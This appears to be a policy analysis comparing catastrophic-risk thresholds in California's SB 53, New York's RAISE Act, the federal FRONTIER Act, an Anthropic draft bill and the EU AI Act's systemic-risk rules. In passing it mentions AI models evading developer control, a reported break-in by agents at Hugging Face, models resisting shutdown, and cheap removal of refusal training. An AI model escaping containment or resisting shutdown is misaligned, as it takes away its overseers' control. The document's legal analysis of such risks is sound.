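Under New York's definition, the harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention. The crime could be one of recklessness or gross negligence, as in SB 53's March version. The definition did not require the harm to come from a single incident, but it was narrower than California's on causation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts California's test of material contribution with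 New York's requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

The New York definition also had stronger consequences. A developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which resembles the ban in SB 1047. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in SB 53. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

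Drafters in the two states almost certainly did not choose their figures independently. Both bills combined 100 people with $1 billion and the unusual phrase "rights in money or property". SB 53 contained that phrase by March, before New York passed its act. But the date of passage does not show who copied whom, because both drafts may have had a common source.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It appears to use California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, instead of New York's original figures. It keeps the 72-hour deadline but drops the ban on deployment. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

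The table compares the definitions in the California and New York bills of 2024 and 2025.

| Law or bill | Casualties | Damage | Single incident? | Listed causes | What depends on the definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million (not for weapons) | No | Weapons; attacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model; comparable grave harms | Safeguards before training, risk assessments, limits on release |
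| SB 53, March 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No | Weapons; cyberattacks; crimes by a model; evading control | Whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 (New York) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Weapons; crimes by a model | Safety protocols, incident reports, ban on deployment at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Weapons; conducting or assisting cyberattacks; serious crimes by a model; evading control | Safety protocols, published assessments, some incident reports, whistleblower protection |
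| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | Frameworks, published assessments, some incident reports, whistleblower protection |

### Illinois and independent audits

Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which also requires independent audits of frontier developers. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the California Assembly's privacy committee had added audits to SB 53 in July 2025 over the objections of technology companies. The audits would have begun in 2030 and checked each year whether a developer was following its own safety protocol, but legislators had dropped them by September 2025.

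Audits could make a harm definition matter more in practice. Under California's law, the developer decides whether its tests address a disaster large enough to meet the law's definition, and the state may never examine that judgement closely. An auditor who had to check it would need a way to tell whether a model could plausibly contribute to 51 casualties or only to 30. The effect depends on whether the auditor reviews the risk assessment itself or only checks that the developer followed its own procedures.

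### Analysis, negotiation or copying?

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion seem to have come more from negotiation and copying than from analysis. Experts advised legislators on which kinds of danger to include, and committee staff explained why frontier models might make it easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. But they gave no similar argument for the amount of harm, except that they wanted a high threshold.

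The casualty figure fell from 100 to 50 while the damage figure stayed at $1 billion, which also suggests that nobody calculated them from a common measure of harm. The change doubled the ratio of damage to casualties from $10 million per casualty to $20 million. If legislators had concluded that the definition should cover smaller disasters, one might expect them to have lowered the damage figure too.

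The figures also did not rise with the weight of the duties. A higher harm threshold might be expected in a law that can block a release than in one that requires a report, because a mistake hurts the developer more. SB 1047 had heavier duties than SB 53 but a lower damage figure. In SB 53, the figures stayed the same when Wiener added most of the duties in July, and the casualty figure fell when legislators were making the bill lighter.

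Companies and trade groups did not argue much about the harm figures either. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said it lacked "clear and objective thresholds", but its examples concerned the likelihood of harm and models evading control. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies focused on company size, trade secrets and penalties. Anthropic, which supported the bill, referred only to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages".

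By contrast, the origin of the revenue threshold is partly on record. Committee staff noted that the original $100 million threshold matched a figure in a transparency proposal Anthropic had published that month.

SB 53's figures can be useful even without a calculation behind them. Legislators had to set a threshold if they wanted developers to know which disasters to assess, and any exact number between 30 and 100 casualties would have been partly arbitrary. The figures are also clearer than the "mass casualties" of SB 1047. The lack of analysis matters less in a disclosure law than it would in a law that used the same figures to keep a model off the market, because a badly chosen threshold in a disclosure law means that a developer assesses too many dangers or too few.

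## Should the same figures decide when the US government may stop a model?

A large developer in California that finds a catastrophic risk in its model must publish a summary of what it found, but can still release the model. Two proposals for a federal law would go further by letting the government suspend a model, and both would use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to limit when it may do so.

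Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a separate draft, the AEGIS Act, in Congress. The draft's rules would apply to Anthropic's own Claude models.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows SB 53 almost word for word. It has the same two figures, the same reference to a single incident and the same exclusions. It does not count a loss in the value of equity as property damage. The main differences are in the clause on weapons.

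One change adds "cyber weapon" to the list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's definition probably does not cover a cyberattack in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step. The bill would cover it if the model helped the gang develop or release a cyber weapon. But the bill does not define the term, so while a self-spreading worm surely counts, a well-written phishing email may not.

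The FRONTIER Act also replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". Modest help can therefore count if people cannot get it elsewhere. But a developer might argue that help is publicly available once a rival's chatbot gives it to anyone who asks. California's exclusion for public information prevents that argument, because information available only from another foundation model does not count as public. The FRONTIER Act copies the exclusion but puts no such limit on the new phrase. In a disclosure law, this gap would at worst leave a paragraph out of a report, but under the FRONTIER Act, one freely downloadable model that helped people grow pathogens could make it harder to suspend every later model that did the same.

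The bill uses California's scope threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so a company that spends a lot but earns little would face the heavier duties sooner than in California. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures but not lower them.

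That seems to conflict with the Under Secretary's instructions to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to account for efficiency gains. Those gains let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The government could not use the bill's emergency power against a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could change that. The Under Secretary could not raise or lower the harm figures.

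The reporting rules are broader than California's. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was injured. It would have 72 hours to report after it had good reason to believe the incident had happened, compared with 15 days in California. The government would therefore hear about many events too small to justify a suspension.

### From audit to suspension

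The bill's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each must hire a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation. The auditor judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

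The harm figures make this test undercount harms relative to benefits. Suppose an auditor expects a model to save 20 lives a year through better medical research, and also to contribute to three separate attacks that each kill 15 people. The 20 lives saved would count as a benefit, but the 45 deaths would not count as a harm because no single attack has more than 50 casualties. The bill also provides no common unit for comparing, say, a faster search for new drugs with a small chance of a pandemic.

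If the auditor finds that a model fails the test in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", the auditor must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral. A finding of imminent catastrophic risk is enough, and the Secretary does not have to weigh it against the model's benefits.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present or impending" describes the risk, so the disaster itself can be further off. A model that creates a foreseeable and material risk of 51 deaths already poses a present catastrophic risk, even if any attack is years away. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend any frontier model that poses a catastrophic risk. A court might well decide that "imminent" must mean something more, particularly in a section about emergency orders.

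A suspension would start with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order could stop a model's development, release or internal use, or only part of these, such as access for certain customers. It would last at most 45 days. Within 10 days of receiving it, the developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would also run the hearing.

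A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. Courts could not consider a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims, so a company could lose 45 days of business without any judge looking at the evidence. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could also lead to up to ten years in prison.

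The Secretary would need staff who could judge within days whether a model might hurt more than 50 people. The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses this weakness.

This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Oddly, that rule would apply only to dangers above the harm figures. An agency could still halt a model that might kill 30 people if another federal law allowed it, but only the Secretary of Commerce could decide whether to halt one that might kill 60.

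### Anthropic's draft

Politico reported on Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same two figures, according to CNA's summary of the report, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft calls such a danger an "enumerated risk", according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

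To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. No other federal agency could suspend a model at all. Developers would hire and pay outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk they found from the draft's list. The policy framework behind the draft, which Anthropic published in June, covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

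| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm figures | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same |
| Causes | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control |
| Who can suspend a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
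| When does a judge see the evidence? | After a final order | Before any suspension |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register with the Commerce Department |

### The argument over the draft

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, was angriest that the draft would stop states from suspending a model while also making the federal power very hard to use. By Calvin's account, showing an imminent risk above the harm figures would not be enough. The head of the agency would also have to explain in detail why nothing short of a suspension would work, and the judge would not have to defer to that explanation. The draft requires the judge to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a frontier model would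 probably be harder than it is now.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected this and other criticism in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, complained there that the draft covers fewer types of risk than some state laws and falls short of Anthropic's June framework. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud.

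Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. Mowshowitz reproduced much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the figures directly from California law, and that they would not relieve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He argued that courts should hold the power to block models to a standard meaningful enough to guard against abuse but low enough for the government to use the power when it needs to.

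His claim about the government's other tools is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic halt access to two of its models. The restrictions lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place, but a company forced to halt access this way could argue that the controls amounted to a suspension.

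That episode also helps explain why Anthropic might want a judge involved. The journalist Kelsey Piper thought the company was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at any moment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more sympathetic to the concern. He pointed out that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse a strong shutdown power, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit that power.

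Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other leading AI companies had. But he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives regulators almost no power to write detailed rules and makes emergency shutdowns harder. He also criticised it for not requiring evaluators to be licensed, since they might compete for business by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. He preferred its provisions on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, and liked that evaluators would work continuously.

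Bullock's verdict seems the fairest overall, but Calvin's objection to the blocking power is more serious. The two proposals have the same harm figures, and the draft is weaker chiefly because of who has to be convinced and how thoroughly. If Cimino wants a power that the government will use when it needs to, relaxing the requirement to rule out every alternative would achieve more than lowering the casualty threshold from 50 to 20.

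### What would happen to state laws?

Both proposals would preempt, or override, some state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law it targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children. Their attorneys general could also request the federal reports and could sue developers for violations.

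California would then lose most of the duties that depend on its harm figures, and it could not adopt the wider incident reporting that Newsom's experts recommended in November. The bill does not list suspending models among the areas closed to states, so California might still be able to create its own shutdown power.

Anthropic's draft covers the same three areas and, as Calvin reads it, would also stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. This could matter soon because eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. Cimino replied that the draft preserves state common law on liability, and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states can regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. Neither assurance clearly covers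 court orders. Liability usually means compensation after harm has occurred, and requiring a company to be able to shut down a model does not let a state decide when the company must do so.

Supporters of preemption argue that different rules in each state are expensive to follow. Cimino added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain regulation. Critics think preemption gives up too much. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act, the longer draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But he judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the preemption, that draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. The FRONTIER Act's preemption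 covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

### Do the figures suit an emergency power?

The figures come from California law, as Cimino says, but that law cannot be used to stop a model. Legislative staff never explained the choice of those amounts.

There is still a good argument for a high threshold. Suspending a model can cost a company far more than filing a report, and it hurts customers who rely on the model. A numerical threshold also gives judges a definite standard to hold officials to, which matters if the officials have a grudge against the company. Governments can deal with many smaller harms through ordinary lawsuits and criminal law.

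A drawback of using the same figures is that they would constrain officials less for pathogens than for cyberattacks. The test under both proposals is the risk of a large disaster, so an official needs evidence only that the harm could exceed the figure. Almost any credible threat from a pathogen that spreads between people could hurt more than 50. For a cyberattack, officials would have to estimate the cost of damage that had not happened yet. They might also have to persuade a judge that break-ins at 2,000 companies were a single incident.

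Chemical attacks could be harder still. Suppose officials learn that a model is helping a group make a nerve agent. They think there is a 70 percent chance that the group will hurt between 10 and 50 people, and a 5 percent chance that it will hurt more than 50. In California, the developer would describe the 5 percent chance in its assessment if it thought the risk was material. If the same threshold governed emergency orders, the government's case would depend entirely on whether 5 percent is "material", and the much likelier smaller attack would be legally irrelevant. A threshold based only on severity would make sense if officials knew the probabilities and had time to argue about them, which they wouldn't in an emergency.

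Using the same definition for disclosure and suspension could also make disclosure less honest. A developer in California loses little by admitting that its model poses a catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same admission would establish much of what the Secretary must find to suspend the model. A developer unsure whether an attack would hurt 45 people or 55 would have a strong reason to report 45. Licensed auditors could correct some of this, but only the largest developers have to hire them.

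Mowshowitz argued that disasters involving AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. His example was the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He wrote that without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the incident would not trigger anything under the thresholds. That claim is too strong, because Anthropic's draft, according to Cimino, requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. A suspension depends on what the model might do next, and a break-in that did little damage can still be evidence of that. But Mowshowitz has a point about the practical difficulty, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that agents which had done limited damage so far might soon cause more than $1 billion in damage.

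The figures are easier to defend for a long suspension than for a short one. A pause of a week or two while experts examine a model is a much smaller burden than a ban of several months, and the government will know less when it orders the pause. It would make sense to allow a short pause on evidence of danger to fewer people, and to require the full 50 people or $1 billion for anything longer. The FRONTIER Act requires less evidence at the provisional stage but keeps the harm figures the same throughout.

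Congress could also do without casualty figures. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, defines the AI it would ban partly by what a system can do, such as breaking into secured computers or continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. Testing for an ability is easier than predicting a death toll, but the ability to break into computers is also useful to people who defend them, so such a rule could stop many models that would never hurt anyone. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes this bill and several rivals, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote. That act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

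### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's draft was still an early, private document in November, according to Baker Botts.

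In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been trying to agree on a separate AI safety bill. Their talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the committee could vote on a bill after the November election at the earliest.

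Democrats won that election and will control both chambers from January. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law, and that lawmakers had not settled whether to override state rules. President Trump, who could veto a bill, has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in the same election, wants federal AI safety standards, with independent checks and fines for companies that violate them.

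## How does a model come to be classed as posing systemic risk in the EU?

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model usually enters this class because of the computing power used to train it, often before anyone has tested it for danger. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and this power does not depend on a casualty or damage threshold.

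### What counts as a systemic risk?

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) ties to the most advanced models. Read strictly, this excludes any danger that a weaker model poses equally. For example, if an older model can write racist abuse as well as a new one can, the abuse is not specific to the new model's capabilities.

The examples in the Act's *Recital 110* support a looser reading. Recitals create no duties, but they explain the purpose of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles. Recital 110 lists the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, which weaker models can also produce. It also lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with weapons and cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and threats to democratic processes. The closest it comes to specifying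 a size is the risk of a chain reaction that "could affect up to an entire city", which describes how far the harm might reach and sets no minimum.

A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. This test is unusual for a safety rule, but it fits the Act's main legal basis, which is the EU's power to regulate that market. Harm to fundamental rights can count as such an impact, so a model that unfairly rejects job applicants across Europe could pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone. The test may exclude a disaster whose effects all fall outside the EU, whereas California's definition includes victims anywhere.

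Under the definition, a model's reach also counts, because widespread use can make a modest fault significant. A model that misreads 1 scan in 10,000 harms few patients if one hospital uses it, but many more if half of Europe's hospitals do.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. This fits a flaw that thousands of companies inherit when they build a model into their products. It fits less well when one terrorist uses a chatbot to grow a pathogen, because the disease spreads between people, not products. Still, the Commission counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the dangers that providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). One could reconcile this with the definition by saying that the dangerous ability spreads along the value chain, since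 every product built on the model may have it.

### Where the term came from

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a whole system will break down, as the banking system nearly did in 2008. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how the term moved from finance into EU technology law. Legislators had already used it, without defining it, in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess dangers such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections.

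Carey points out that "systemic risk" has a wider meaning in the AI Act than in finance. It covers a model's effects on society as well as failures that spread within a connected system. Bank supervisors also have past crises to study, while most of AI's systemic risks are still speculative.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, according to the archive European Sources Online. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal on 9 December. In the negotiations, they added rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT. Carey thinks they introduced the concept of systemic risk late and hastily, and that it mostly stands for uncertainty about what such models might do.

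### Two routes into the class

Only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission looked at eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather is not general-purpose, however much computing power its training used.

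Article 51(1) classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can specify these in delegated acts, which are secondary rules that the Parliament or national governments can block. Until it does, classification in practice depends mostly on training compute, because a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model passes 10^25 operations or is a heavily modified version of a model already classed as posing systemic risk.

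A company should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the company has two weeks to send the Commission the figure, to two significant digits, and explain its method. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists, because its own later fine-tuning also counts.

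The threshold stays fixed until someone amends it, but the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have been among the best when the Act passed and be well behind a few years later, but the law would still presume that it had high-impact capabilities.

### Contesting the classification

A provider notifying the European Commission of its model can argue under *Article 52* that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The easier argument is that the model is weak, which the provider can support with benchmark scores, or with forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model on poor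 data has a reasonable case, but one that used 3 × 10^26 would need a very strong argument.

A provider can also accept that its model is among the most capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. This argument looks almost impossible to win, because the Commission will not take a model out of the class on the basis of safeguards such as filters or refusal training. The provider can use these safeguards later to show that it is reducing the risk, as the law requires.

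The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also classify a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

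Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider. As reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, they include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output a model handles, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under the annex, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach.

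After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only for new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has extra duties as soon as the model meets that condition, even if the provider never notifies the Commission. If the Commission designates a model instead, the duties start only on the day it informs the provider. If a small model turned out to be excellent at designing pathogens, its provider would have no duty to assess systemic risk until the Commission had noticed the model, designated it and informed the provider.

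### Working out the compute

Suppose a company plans a model with 80 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training data. The 6 × P × D formula gives:

6 × (8 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) = 8.64 × 10^24

The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to calculate how the parameters should change. The result is 14 percent below the threshold.

Now suppose that 1 trillion of those tokens are synthetic. The company's older model, which has 400 billion parameters, wrote 3 trillion tokens, and staff discarded the worst 2 trillion. Writing text takes only the two operations per parameter, and the discarded tokens count too:

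2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24

The total is now about 1.1 × 10^25, so the company has to notify the Commission. It could have left the synthetic text out of the total if that text had been publicly available, since nobody could easily tell it apart from other public data.

Developers often use less precise arithmetic to save money, but this does not lower a model's compute total, because the Commission counts every operation equally. If they combine existing models, the compute used to produce each model's weights counts toward the total.

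With the permitted 30 percent margin of error, a company that reports 8.64 × 10^24 could have a true figure of about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The company must notify if it can foresee that its model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold, so waiting for the exact total is risky.

### When someone else modifies the model

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run begins as further development of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission considers a change significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

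For the model above, a third of the original training compute is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A law firm that retrained all 80 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of legal documents would use 2.4 × 10^22, or about 0.2 percent of the original compute. It would have to train on more than 7 trillion tokens to become a provider. If a company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guide figure for a model in the systemic-risk class is a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently large enough to reach these levels.

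This rule suits ordinary business customers, but it is a poor test for the modification that should worry regulators most, because someone with access to a model's weights can remove much of its refusal training with very little compute. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" changed significantly. However, few people who remove safeguards from models are likely to file risk assessments.

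The original provider may instead have to plan for small modifications. The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change a model's risks, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of small ones.

### Does training compute measure danger?

Training compute is a fairly good guide to a model's general ability because it combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number, and models with more of both tend to do better across many tasks. Few organisations could cross the threshold by accident, because few can afford enough chips.

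Training compute is a weaker guide to danger than to capability. Two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in what they know about viruses if one developer removed virology papers from its training data. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and treats 10^25 floating-point operations as an "initial threshold" that should be updated and supplemented with benchmarks.

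Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and ability. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train one year would take 10^25 the next and about 3 × 10^24 the year after. The model trained in the third year would be just as dangerous as the first but well below the threshold.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, has a similar effect. Training a small model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the threshold. Even if the larger model took 10^26 operations to train, those do not count toward the small model's total.

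The total also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers, although the training that teaches it to reason counts towards the 10^25 threshold. Many recent models reason through a problem at length before answering, and they often solve harder problems when they have more time. A user who pays for an hour of reasoning instead of a minute may get a much more capable system with the same training total.

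These objections are reasons to lower the threshold, but there is also an argument for raising it. As companies build larger models, more of the models above 10^25 FLOP fall behind the most capable ones, and their providers have to carry out expensive assessments of models that add little danger. Any compute threshold low enough to include efficient small models will also include mediocre large ones.

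Defenders of compute thresholds, including California's expert working group, usually argue that compute is only a first filter. This argument is stronger in the EU than in California because the Commission can correct the threshold's mistakes, either by accepting a provider's arguments against classification or by designating a model that the threshold missed.

However, the two corrections will probably not work equally well. A company with a weak model above the threshold has a strong incentive to tell the Commission that the model is weak. But the Commission and its scientific panel have to find a dangerous model below the threshold themselves, because its developer has no such incentive to report it. They might find a famous model quickly, but a little-known one that people download and run on their own computers could go unnoticed for months.

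Carey objects more broadly that the Act puts models either in the class or outside it, while the rest of the law adjusts duties to the level of risk. The Commission softens this somewhat by asking for measures in proportion to the systemic risks. Carey also argues that the thresholds give companies too little guidance in advance. This seems a weak criticism of the 10^25 figure, which a company can check with a short calculation. It applies better to "high-impact capabilities", since a company just below the threshold cannot know whether the Commission will decide that its model is equivalent to the best models.

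### Could the threshold change?

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks, which might address the problem of efficient small models better than a new compute figure would.

The Commission had not committed to a change when Bertuzzi reported in April 2026. It has taken advice on classification from a pool of experts set up by its Joint Research Centre, and has said it will keep looking for other ways to assess a model's general ability that are easy to apply.

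The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, according to the European Commission's consolidated text, which marks the Omnibus's changes. The package mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

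### What classification brings

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, though open-source developers can be exempt from this if their model is not classed as posing systemic risk.

Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for providers of models classed as posing systemic risk (EU Monitor, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). Providers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. Most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply.

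The main difference from California is that the EU requires the provider to reduce the risk, and the Commission can judge whether it has done enough. SB 53 instead holds a large developer to its own published framework. The EU duties last for the model's whole life, starting well before release.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, gives it misleading information, refuses it access to a model, or ignores a measure it has requested. The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Following the Code of Practice may reduce a fine.

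### Inspections and emergency orders

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. When the European Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the weights, the source code and any access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch how inspectors test the model. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must check whether they have had contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

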